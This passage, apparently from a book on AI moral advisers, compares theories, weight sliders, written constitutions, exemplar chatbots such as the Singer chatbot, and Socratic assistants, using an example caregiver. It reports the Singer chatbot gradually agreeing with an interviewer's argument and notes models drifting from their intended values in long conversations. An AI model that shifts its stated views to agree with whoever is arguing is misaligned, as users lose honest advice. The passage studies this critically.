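Peter Singer, the utilitarian whose argument about giving to the very poor came up earlier, has a chatbot that anyone can question at petersinger.ai. Sankalpa Ghose created it in dialogue with Singer. According to *Sentience and Beyond*, a published interview with the chatbot, it draws on Singer's writings, presentations, recipes and personal qualities. In *Is that what I think like?*, Ghose (2025) says he and Singer tested prototypes on themselves and their colleagues.

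The philosopher Matti Häyry, who conducted the interview, knows Singer personally. In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?* (Häyry, 2025), he found the chatbot's answers close to what he would have expected from Singer, except that it avoided confrontation at some crucial points. Singer had the same impression.

Singer and the chatbot disagreed about research on roundworms. Häyry asked the chatbot whether researchers should stop using *C. elegans*, a roundworm a millimetre long, if it shows some signs of sentience. The chatbot first gave a standard utilitarian answer, that the harm to the worms is negligible and the benefits of research may be huge. Häyry then argued that, as a precaution, scientists should stop exposing the worms to smells they try to avoid if nobody can be sure that they feel nothing. The chatbot's answers gradually moved towards his view, but Singer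 replied that science needs trade-offs and that it would be odd to ban bad smells for roundworms when flatulence in public is legal.

Häyry wonders whether the chatbot might have been right about where Singer's published work leads. On this view, Singer is just one interpreter of his own books, and his present opinion need not be authoritative. But the interview is weak evidence that the books favour the worms, because the chatbot moved towards precaution only after Häyry had argued for it. It may have been agreeing with Häyry, much as the models in Liscio and colleagues' long conversations drifted from the values they were meant to favour. Someone could check by giving a fresh copy of the chatbot the opposite argument. If it agreed with that too, its final answer would be little evidence of what Singer's work implies.

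In *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, Singer (2025) accepts that his past writings may sometimes suggest an answer he now rejects. He can then say he was mistaken and explain why, and readers can judge his reasons. He points out that this works while he is alive. Rosa can no longer reject a view she expressed in a letter.

He also defends the chatbot's mildness as a sensible default, because he speaks more bluntly to a colleague than to a school student and the chatbot often can't tell which it is talking to. Ghose could train it to ask. Mildness could still mislead a user who needs bluntness. If Ana were talking herself into choosing the care home because she was tired, the real Singer might tell her so.

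In another informal check, the Inter-American Development Bank put the same questions to Singer and the chatbot. Its *From Digital Doppelgänger to the Real Philosopher* describes the answers as strikingly aligned, though Singer thought the chatbot might be a bit more cautious than he is. The philosopher Nigel Warburton, in *Everyday Philosophy*, was less impressed. The chatbot responded to general questions about ethics with short, clear explanations of utilitarianism, and it answered as Singer only on some specific topics. A user who names Singer may therefore get roughly the same answers as if she had named utilitarianism.

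### Whom to admire, and on what record

Ana has to decide whom to admire before the adviser can help her, and that decision itself takes moral judgment. John, in Klincewicz's example, thinks Chinese people don't count morally, and he might well name someone who shares his prejudice. Zagzebski grants that a whole community could be badly wrong about its exemplars.

One of Zagzebski's own examples shows how hard it can be to choose a person to emulate. Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector and former thief in occupied Poland, hid Jews in the sewers for months and risked his life to feed them. Birondo (2017), reviewing her book *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, notes that Socha at first helped only because they paid him, and that he hoped to redeem his past sins. Birondo also asks about people who seem courageous in pursuing terrible ends, such as the attackers of 11 September 2001. He suspects that the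 theory has no good answer when cultures admire different people, and hopes that it doesn't come down to "some kind of cosmic Gallup poll".

Choosing an exemplar takes moral judgment, but so does choosing a theory or setting weights, so this isn't a special objection to exemplars. An exemplar does bring more with it, though. When Ana names Rosa, she takes on Rosa's views about money, doctors and what daughters owe their fathers, including some she has never heard of. Zagzebski would reply that a person admirable in one respect is worth imitating only in that respect. But then Ana has to say which of Rosa's traits she admires, which means choosing values from a list again. Zagzebski cites research by Lawrence Walker and Karl Hennig that distinguishes just, brave and caring exemplars. A just exemplar might insist on keeping the promise, while a caring one would look first at how Ana's father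 is doing.

Ana may also choose whom to emulate based on the answer she wants. Rosa kept her husband at home, while Ana's friend Inés moved her mother into a good care home and visited every afternoon. Ana may admire both, and if she already leans towards one option, she will find it easy to decide that she admires the woman who chose it more than the other.

The record of a person's life can also be incomplete or second-hand. Rosa wrote many of her letters to reassure relatives, so they may leave out the nights when she lost her temper. The *Analects*, the main source for Confucius, combines his teachings with his students' observations of him and some of their own teachings, so a virtual Confucius would imitate the students as well as him.

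A person's writings can also differ from their conduct. Singer's ethics gives a stranger's interests the same weight as a relative's. In 1999, the *New Yorker* reported that he was helping to pay for carers for his mother, who had Alzheimer's disease, and that he had found such questions harder than he used to think, because it is different when it's your mother. A chatbot based mainly on his books might answer Ana from the theory, even though what he did for his mother is closer to her problem.

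The worst case is an exemplar who turns out not to have been admirable. Zagzebski's book presents Jean Vanier as an exemplar, along with Socha and Confucius. Vanier founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together, and someone in Ana's position might well have named him. In 2020, the year after his death, an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche found credible evidence that he had sexually abused at least six women. *Moral Exemplarity* (2024), which critiques Zagzebski's account of how people identify exemplars, discusses Vanier.

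Her theory allows for such mistakes, since people can also discover that something they took for gold is not gold. But a model trained on Vanier's books would give the same gentle advice after 2020 as before. Some of that advice may still be good, because a bad man can be right about patience, but Ana would have lost her reason to accept it without checking.

Even an accurate record won't cover every question. Rosa never had to consider a day centre, because her town didn't have one. The adviser has to infer what she would have thought of it, and her letters may support several answers. To avoid misleading Ana, it should show her which parts of its advice come from the letters and which it has inferred.

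### Several mentors instead of one

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, propose a system of several AI mentors, none of which has final authority. They imagine virtual versions of Socrates, the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, Confucius and some modern thinkers, each with a distinct point of view, arguing with the user and with one another. They compare the transcript to a book that keeps growing, with the user as co-author and editor. Developers could add mentors one at a time. Volkman and Gabriels cite the Dennett model as part of their evidence that the technology is within reach.

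The proposal is partly a reply to Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021) and to earlier work by Lara and Jan Deckers. Their assistant questions the user as Socrates did, supplying facts and checking her logic while staying neutral between moral views. Volkman and Gabriels object that the real Socrates had a point of view and was "not a neutral librarian". They want each mentor to be opinionated, like a good book, and the system as a whole to be balanced, like a library.

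They call the modules mentors but insist that these are tools, much closer to books than to people. Like a good human mentor, a module doesn't dictate what to do, and the user has to exercise her own judgment to benefit. So they would measure success as teachers do with philosophy students, by how clearly, cogently, profoundly and sensitively the user takes part in the conversation. On this approach, it matters less whether the advice matches what Epictetus would have said, because users aren't meant to obey him.

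Ana could benefit a lot from such a conversation. The Confucian mentor might ask what respect for her father requires now that he is ill. The Stoic might ask what she can control, which includes how she speaks to him at three in the morning but not his illness. If one mentor misrepresents the person it imitates, the others may expose the weak argument. When the mentors disagree, Ana can see that the answer depends on whom she asks, which she would not have seen with a single exemplar.

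If one language model plays all the mentors, they may be less diverse than their names suggest. Ana's Confucius and Epictetus might both be cautious, for example. Using different underlying models would help somewhat. It is also unclear whether users would learn to reason better or only borrow fluent arguments. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's remark that AI makes it easier to act as if one had a special form of intelligence than to be cognitively enhanced. Volkman and Gabriels consider the effect on students an empirical question. A fair test would have to measure how people reason after they stop using the program.

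They also concede that their system might make moral improvement harder, which they welcome because they think philosophers are supposed to make things harder. The conversation may even end in *aporia*, Greek for being at a loss. That is fine in a seminar, but Ana has to stop listening and choose at some point because her father needs somewhere to sleep.

### What Rosa would do and what she would advise

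Even if Rosa was admirable, the letters are honest and the model imitates her perfectly, copying her could still be wrong for Ana. Johnson (2003) raised this problem for virtue ethics in general in *Virtue and Right*. He criticizes a common criterion of right action, which Nieswandt and Hlobil state in *Virtues for the Imperfect*: an action is right for someone in certain circumstances if and only if a fully virtuous agent would characteristically do it in those circumstances.

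McAleer (2010), in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics*, retells one of Johnson's cases, in which a habitual liar who wants to reform might benefit from listing the lies she tells and thinking about them. A fully honest person would never keep such a list because she would have no lies to record. By the criterion, then, the liar shouldn't keep one either, which is bad advice. McAleer adds that he should avoid the ice cream aisle, even though a temperate person could walk through it safely. Nieswandt and Hlobil explain that such counterexamples can be constructed by finding a situation that only an imperfect person could be in and in which there is still something right to do.

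Most of Ana's limits come from her circumstances. She has a job and no sister nearby, and an adviser can account for both by asking what Rosa, whom Ana admires, would do in the same situation. But Ana also loses her temper when she hasn't slept, and she has twice shouted at her father until he cried. She ought to make sure that she is never alone with him after several bad nights. Rosa, as Ana remembers her, would have stayed patient, so she would have had no reason to make such an arrangement. The adviser could imagine Rosa with Ana's temper, but then it would no longer be imagining the person Ana admires.

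A natural reply is that Ana should ask what Rosa would advise her to do. The liar's honest friend can recommend the list without needing one herself. Rosa can likewise take Ana's temper into account without sharing it, so her advice may differ from what she would do herself.

| What Ana asks | A plausible answer |
|---|---|
| What did Rosa do? | She nursed her husband at home until he died |
| What would Rosa do in Ana's place? | Care for him at home, with fewer hours at work |
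| What would Rosa advise Ana to do? | Use the day centre, and pay someone to take over after bad nights |

Only the last answer uses what Rosa told her overworked friend. A system that imitates people by predicting what they would do themselves would recommend care at home and present this as Rosa's view, although she might have been horrified by the advice.

Zagzebski's theory is partly protected against Johnson's objection because she defines a right act by what the admirable person would judge the reasons to favour, and a person can judge the reasons in someone else's situation. She also admits that an act may be right for her, or even her duty, even if no exemplar would do it, since no exemplar is exactly like her. Her 2010 definition of a duty is more vulnerable to the objection because it refers to what the admirable person would feel compelled to do, and Rosa would never have felt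 compelled to protect her husband from her own temper.

Tiberius, in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, proposes another solution, which is to define a right action by the virtuous person's reasons rather than her actions. If Rosa acted to keep her husband comfortable and to be loyal to him, Ana could act on the same reasons and choose the day centre. McAleer objects with the example of the television series *Dexter*, in which a serial killer and his step-sister, a police detective, both want justice and a safer city. Reasons this broad can support almost any action, while the two people may not share more precise ones. An adviser that searched Rosa's letters for her reasons would face the same difficulty. Loyalty could support any of Ana's three options. "I could not bear for strangers to wash him" is precise enough to guide a choice, but Ana may not feel that way.

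One of McAleer's solutions reverses the criterion, so that an action is wrong if and only if a fully vicious person would characteristically do it. Ana could try this by naming someone she is determined not to be like, such as a cousin who moved his mother into a home and stopped visiting. This rules out abandoning her father, and perhaps requires her to visit regularly if she chooses the care home, but it leaves all three options open, so it is more useful for ruling out advice than for producing it.

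Asking for advice is the best of these replies for a practical adviser, but it requires more from the system. Rosa's letters record what she did far more often than what she told other people to do. Good people can also be poor advisers, and someone who managed six years without help may assume that anyone could. Most importantly, the advice depends on facts about Ana that the letters don't contain. She would have to tell the adviser about the shouting, which may be hardest to admit to something that writes like Rosa.

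## How much of a moral view each kind of choice can record

Ana can name Rosa or pick "utilitarianism" with a single word. Naming Rosa also gives the adviser two hundred letters, while picking "utilitarianism" gives it no information about how Ana differs from everyone else who picked it. A rough way to compare the four forms is to count the settings each offers and convert the count into bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A menu of eight theories gives 3 bits, because three answers can single out one of eight.

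### Counting the settings

If Ana divides her confidence among the eight theories in steps of 10 per cent, she can do it in 19,448 ways, or about 14 bits. Nineteen sliders with nine positions each, one for each of Schwartz's values, can be set in 9¹⁹ ways (about 1.35 × 10¹⁸), or about 60 bits.

Many of those settings give the same advice on any particular decision. Three options have only six strict rankings (3 × 2 × 1), so apart from ties, each of the 1.35 × 10¹⁸ settings gives one of six answers. Ana's three sliders produce fewer than six, because with the ratings in her table, the ranking depends only on the weight of the promise divided by the combined weight of her father's safety and her own life.

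| Ratio | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Care home, day centre, care at home |
| 0.4 to 0.75 | Care home, care at home, day centre |
| 0.75 to 1.33 | Care at home, care home, day centre |
| Above 1.33 | Care at home, day centre, care home |

Her three sliders have eleven positions each, but the 1,331 possible settings produce only four rankings and two recommendations. She could swap the weights on her father's safety and her own life, which sounds like a large moral change, without changing the ranking.

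Other questions would separate settings that agree on this one. For example, the weight on Ana's own life might decide whether she should take a job abroad. The 19 sliders have 9¹⁹ possible settings, which equals 3³⁸, and a recommendation among three options can divide them into at most three groups. The adviser would therefore have to answer at least 38 such questions to tell all the settings apart, which would take more than three years at one question a month.

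Text can record more. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries only 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, because readers can guess much of what comes next. Ana's four clauses have about 310 characters, so they carry roughly 190 to 400 bits. Some of those bits record only wording, since "Do not leave my father in serious danger" and "Keep my father out of serious danger" are different texts that express the same moral view.

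Sentences differ from sliders more in what they can express than in how many bits they hold. A sentence can add a condition, a reason or a consideration that nobody had listed, while a slider only sets a number that the formula always uses in the same way. But the system has to work out how to apply the sentence, as it did with "serious danger" and "live in a care home".

This is even more true of an exemplar. Rosa's two hundred letters contain far more than four clauses do, but Ana chose only Rosa's name. Picking one person out of a million takes 20 bits, and the rest comes from Rosa's life, which Ana did not shape and may not know well. The letters therefore record a great deal of Rosa's moral view, but the only part of Ana's they record is her trust in Rosa.

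### Conditions, effort and revision

A designer could let a promise count only in some situations by offering separate sliders for each situation. Suppose it matters whether the person Ana made the promise to wants it kept, whether he is clear-headed and whether he is trying to spare her. Those three conditions make eight situations, so Ana would need 24 sliders instead of three, while in a constitution she could cover the same conditions by adding one sentence.

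The forms also differ in how much work they require and how easily a user can check and change them. The times in the table are rough guesses.

| | Can it record a condition? | Effort | How to check that it took effect | Changing one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Only conditions the theory already contains | Seconds | Compare the advice under two theories | Needs a different version of the theory, or an exception |
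| Weights | Only with separate sliders for each situation | Minutes | Move a slider and compare the scores | Easy, but the advice may not change |
| Constitution | Yes | An hour or more | Delete a clause and ask again | Easy, but a new clause may conflict with an old one |
| Exemplar | If the person's record includes a similar case | Seconds for a famous person, days for an aunt | Read the passages behind the advice | Hard, since the record is someone else's |

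For weights, the check works only if the adviser shows its scores. Without them, users may be unable to tell what their weights changed, like the people in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' experiment, who usually could not see the effect of several sliders they had just set.

A constitution can record more only if its author can put her view into words. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) argue in *Co-Constructing Alignment* that this is often difficult, because people act on many values they can't state and typed text is an awkward way to express something abstract. They ran workshops in which 12 people who used language models for research imagined better ways of correcting a model. The participants proposed maps and sliders, among other things. This is weak evidence that people prefer sliders to text, because the organisers had given them a set of interface parts that included sliders.

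### A slider against a typed request

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a slider with typed requests. It studied general personalisation, through tasks such as choosing a restaurant or a present, so it is only indirect evidence about moral advice. Each task involved one preference, such as budget against luxury. The 14 participants first rated their own preferences from 1 to 10, then used four versions of a chatbot built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, with a different one for each task.

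In the slider version, participants set the preference anywhere from −100 to 100, and activation steering shifted the model's answers to match. In the calibration version, they compared pairs of answers before the conversation, and the system moved the setting towards the answers they liked. The learned version adjusted the setting in the background when a participant complained, for example, that something was too expensive. The last version had no setting, and participants had to type whatever they wanted the chatbot to know.

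The researchers measured how far an answer leaned toward budget or luxury by comparing its language with online reviews of cheap and expensive places. They measured the other preferences in much the same way, then correlated the results with participants' ratings of themselves.

| Version | Correlation with the user's own rating | Participants who liked it best |
|---|---|---|
| Typed requests only | 0.11 | 0 |
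| Learned | 0.26 | 5 |
| Slider | 0.46 | 6 |
| Calibration | 0.59 | 3 |

Typing came last in both columns, but this result has several weaknesses. A correlation of 0.46 among 14 people would not be statistically significant, so the paper's very low p-values must come from counting each reply as a separate observation, although one person's replies are not independent. Bo and colleagues describe their typing-only version as a relatively weak baseline because it gave people no help stating what they wanted. Participants' ratings of satisfaction and of how much control they felt they had also did not differ significantly between versions.

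Calibration produced the answers that matched users best, but the setting it arrived at had almost no correlation with the answers the chatbot gave (0.04). One participant's calibration wrongly settled on a strong preference for cheap presents, and the participant then kept typing requests for designer brands. The good match may therefore be partly due to what participants typed.

The tasks also suited sliders, because each involved a single preference with two clear ends. Even so, one participant worried that the chatbot might understand a slider's label differently from the user, and liked calibration because it asks questions "instead of just picking a word that you and the AI are defining differently". This kind of mismatch would be a much bigger worry with "promises" than with "luxury".

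A similar test of moral advice could start by having people write down their verdicts on a set of dilemmas. Half of them would then set sliders, and the other half would write a page of principles. Both groups would need the same amount of time, because a page of text would probably beat three sliders if people had several hours to write it. The better form would be the one whose adviser came closer to people's verdicts on dilemmas that were new to it.

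### Learning a standard from verdicts

People who can't state their standards can often still judge a case. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) built a program that learns a principle from such judgments. It gives each possible action a whole number for every relevant duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. An ethicist says which of two actions is better, and the program subtracts the worse action's numbers from the better one's.

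The running example is a car that can take control from its driver. Suppose the driver keeps drifting out of the lane on an empty road. Taking control scores 1 for staying in the lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, while leaving the driver in charge scores −1 and 1. The ethicists think the car should take control, so the program stores the case as +2 for staying in the lane and −2 for autonomy.

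From cases like this, GenEth learns a set of minimum differences, not weights. After four driving cases, it counts one action as preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. It is better by at least 1 at staying in the lane.
2. It is better by at least 1 at preventing a collision.
3. It is no more than 1 worse on the lane and on autonomy, and no more than 3 worse at preventing imminent harm to people.

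Four cases are too few. If two actions differ only in that one is 3 points worse at preventing harm to people, the third condition holds whichever action comes first, so each counts as preferable to the other and they tie. The program would need another verdict to rank the safer action higher.

Ana might think that a gain of 3 points in her father's safety justifies breaking her promise completely, and that a smaller gain doesn't justify bending it at all. Minimum differences could record this view, but additive scoring cannot, because no pair of fixed weights gives both results.

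GenEth also handles contradictions well. If two cases have the same numbers but opposite verdicts, it treats the conflict as a sign that something is missing, rather than compromising between the verdicts. The ethicist then has to add a new feature or rate the existing ones more finely. If Ana judged that her father should stay at home in one case and move in another that looked identical, she would have to look for the difference, and she might realise that in the second case he had asked to go. She can therefore add considerations that emerge from her own cases, which a fixed set of sliders doesn't allow.

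Each feature must be fixed as something to maximise or something to minimise, so keeping a promise can't count for an action in one case and against it in another unless someone splits it into two features. Someone also has to turn each case into whole numbers, which doesn't make it any easier to judge how far a day centre breaks the promise.

Anderson and Anderson meant their program for autonomous machines and wanted its verdicts to come from a consensus of ethicists. They think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree, and Ana's decision may well be one of these. A personal version would use her own verdicts, without the check that a consensus provides. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* traces the method to the philosopher John Rawls's account of reflective equilibrium. The method relies on cases where experts have clear intuitions. Ana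 has no clear intuitions about her three options, which is why she is asking, but she may have some about simpler cases, such as a weekend of respite care.

### Interviews and personal records

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) start with a chatbot that asks people how a model should respond to a particular question, such as what to do about disobedient children, and helps them work out what they think matters in answering it. The results go onto "values cards".

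Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, "What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" defines values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. When you pick a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you need it to be open, but you value being able to talk closely there. This definition produces much more specific entries than a menu does. One question in the paper's trial came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A menu might offer "tradition", but one participant's criterion was whether the model could help her find people with more life experience who could give her perspective. That is specific enough for a model to act on and for a reader to judge whether it has done so.

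In the trial, 89.1 per cent of a representative sample of 500 Americans felt that the process represented them well. The trial did not test whether a model gave them faithful advice, because Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model to later work. They also aimed to train one model for everyone. Participants compared cards and said which value was wiser in a given context, and the comparisons form a "moral graph" for training that model.

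This kind of interview would suit Ana in one respect. Each card belongs to a context, so she could hold different values about promises to her father and promises to colleagues. But the method restricts what counts as a value, because Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish values from rules, norms and goals. If Ana's promise binds her, it does so whether or not she finds keeping it meaningful. A card about "letting my father feel that I have not left him" might describe what she cherishes without recording any obligation to keep her promise.

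The chatbot also helps word the values. Participants said they finished the interview with a better idea of what was important to them. The interview may have uncovered values they already held, or given them well-phrased ones that they were happy to adopt. Asking them again a month later, with a different interviewer, would help to show which.

Personal records require even less from the user. Giubilini and colleagues propose a language model, iSAGE, that would learn from material the user selects, such as her reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, questionnaire answers and transcripts of conversations about dilemmas. It could also use data on her behaviour. Its advice might be that someone with her history puts family before career and so would probably choose one option over another, and it would come with reasons and a level of confidence. Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge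 that nobody has yet tested language models for this purpose.

Such a model would learn from thousands of small choices, more than any constitution could list. However, it would predict what Ana would do, when she asked what she ought to do. It would also miss anything that left no record. Ana's emails may show how often she cancelled dinner with friends, but probably not what she thought about on the drive home from visiting her father.

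### Questions instead of advice

All of these methods give the system a stored standard to apply for the user. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, would rather do without one. One of their two objections to advisers that work from preset values, such as those Savulescu and his co-authors propose, is that the user is too passive. Once Ana has set her weights, she only decides whether to accept the result, so if the software stopped working, she might decide no better than before she had it.

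Lara and Deckers also object that the adviser never encourages the user to question the values themselves. They concede that she can re-rank them whenever she likes, but they doubt that she will, especially if she believes her decision rests on advice from a reliable machine. Savulescu and Maslen had admitted that their adviser might encourage deference instead of deeper reflection.

Their alternative is the Socratic assistant that Volkman and Gabriels criticised. Ana would answer first. The assistant would then check her facts and logic, ask what she meant by unclear words, and tell her how moral philosophers have dealt with similar questions. It would also tell her if her view was far from common sense, without assuming that common sense was right. It could warn her that she had slept badly. She would make the final decision, and the assistant could then help her carry it out.

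Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, support Socratic assistants with an argument about how people learn. Someone can tell you that it is raining, or point at the window so that you see it for yourself. If you later discover that he is unreliable, you lose your reason to believe what he told you, but you can still trust what you saw. You can even learn from someone who is joking. In their example, a biologist notices a real mistake in her statistics when a colleague teases her, as he always does, about getting them wrong. A language model can likewise prompt a good thought without being an authority on anything.

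This largely removes the problem of recording a moral view, since Ana can keep hers in her head. The harder question is whether the assistant can examine her view without introducing its own. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that keep the assistant from favouring particular values or theories, and *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* relies on criteria of good procedure to keep it neutral. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, is sceptical and asks what would determine which questions and objections the assistant raised. Giubilini and colleagues suspect that the assistant's emphasis on logical rigour leaves too little room for emotion.

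One of Lara and Deckers's own examples supports the sceptics. A user justifies one act because it serves everyone's happiness, and says another is required out of respect for a person, whatever its effect on everyone's happiness. Lara and Deckers think the assistant should ask her for a further criterion that makes the two judgments consistent, because judgments should cohere in the light of one ultimate value. A pluralist would see nothing to fix, but this assistant would keep pushing her towards a single theory as if logic required it. A more neutral assistant would ask how she decides when her values conflict, and accept "it depends on the case" as a possible answer.

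### When the user changes her mind

Giubilini and colleagues object more broadly that all the earlier designs, including Socratic assistants as well as theories and weights, treat personal morality as static. People often don't know what they value until they have chosen, and the choice can shape the value. Their example is an environmentalist whose family lives a flight away. She may not know whether her carbon footprint or her family matters more to her until she has booked the ticket or stayed at home. Ana might similarly need a month of the day centre to learn how much her promise means to her.

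Users can revise their settings after surprising advice, like Giubilini and Savulescu's utilitarian who moved to a milder theory. The 2024 paper objects that, between revisions, such an adviser still works from fixed inputs and may no longer fit the user's values. This is also true of a will, which people review from time to time for that reason. The objection is stronger when a user's values have changed without her noticing, because then she has no reason to open the settings.

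A system that updates itself would not depend on her noticing, but it has a different problem, which an example in the 2024 paper illustrates. Alex cares deeply about family, but her new job means long hours and travel, and she sees her parents less. iSAGE would point out the growing gap between her values and her behavior. It would also report that family had become less important to her relative to her career over the past year. Both conclusions come largely from the same calendar and emails. To the extent that Alex's values have changed, she isn't failing to live up to them, and the data alone can't show whether her values have changed or only her behavior has.

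Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that keeps to the values a user started with may miss a real change, while one that follows whatever she now professes may help her make excuses. If she rejects advice based on her own stated ideals, the system may have misunderstood her, she may have changed, or she may still hold the ideals but be unwilling to make the sacrifices they require. "I never believed that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change, but someone making excuses could say either.

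His solution is for the adviser and the user to reason together, with each obliged to explain their reasoning to the other. The adviser should ask for more justification when a change is sudden, large and poorly explained than when it is small and has an obvious cause.

Suppose that at three in the morning Ana lowers the promise slider from 8 to 5, which switches the recommendation from care at home to the care home. When asked why, she types that she can't do another night. That might be an excuse, or she might have learned that she had badly underestimated how hard the promise would be to keep. Lang says the adviser should not veto changes, but he also wants it to refuse changes the user hasn't supported with reasons. In practice, such a refusal could be hard to distinguish from a veto, because the adviser would be judging whether Ana's reasons for changing her own standards were good enough.

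Milder rules would let Ana keep control of the standards. The adviser could accept the change at once, save the old setting and show her the advice under both for a week. Or she could decide in advance, while calm, that changes she makes at night take effect the next day. Both rules are simple to apply to weights or clauses because the old version is still available for comparison. A model that keeps learning from her messages has no earlier version to compare unless its developers save copies.

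### Combining the forms

Users can choose more than one form. Some participants in Bo and colleagues' study liked to set one preference with the slider and type everything else. Similarly, a moral adviser could take its general outlook from a theory and its exceptions from the user's own text.

Suppose Ana picks act utilitarianism and adds one sentence: "Do not recommend a care home for my father unless he tells me, clearly and after thinking about it, that he wants to move into one." The well-being scores invented earlier were 3 for the care home, 2 for the day centre and −1 for care at home. Her exception rules out the care home, so the adviser recommends the day centre. If her father later tells her, clearly and after thinking about it, that he wants to move into a care home, the exception no longer applies and the adviser recommends the care home.

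With the exception in place, Ana also doesn't have to resolve the dispute within the theory over what well-being is, at least for this decision. When the system deducted points for frustrating her father's old wish, the care home dropped to 0 and the day centre won. Now the day centre wins whether or not the system deducts those points. She also has a theory to fall back on for questions she did not foresee, such as whether to sell his flat, where her four clauses offered little guidance.

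She could combine the same sentence with sliders. The adviser would use her weights for most purposes but exclude the care home until her father asks to move, when it would also set the weight on the promise to zero. The proof that no single weight can express a conditional promise doesn't apply here, because a written rule changes the weight. The sliders alone would still rank care at home above the day centre, so she might also want a written minimum for safety.

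Whether a theory with exceptions is coherent depends on why Ana chose the theory. If she uses utilitarianism as a sensible default, she can add exceptions freely. If she thinks it is true, an exception for her own father is hard to defend, because the theory counts everyone's interests equally. She would have to argue that the exception does more good overall, or admit that she is asking for advice she believes is wrong. Lang's question about excuses also applies, since Ana could write the same exception in her settings whether she thinks the theory is too demanding or just doesn't want to do what it demands.

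Exceptions can also pile up. If Ana adds one whenever the advice surprises her, the adviser will end up agreeing with everything she already thought, and she will lose the chance to find out she was mistaken. Before saving a new exception, an adviser could reduce this risk by asking whether she would want the same exception to apply to somebody else's father.

A program could save Ana some of the writing by drafting clauses from her verdicts on simple cases, an interview or her letters. She could then correct the clauses before the adviser used them. The draft would show her what the program had concluded about her, which a model trained directly on her records would not. She would have to read it with some suspicion, because it is easier to approve a sentence that sounds right than to notice a missing condition.
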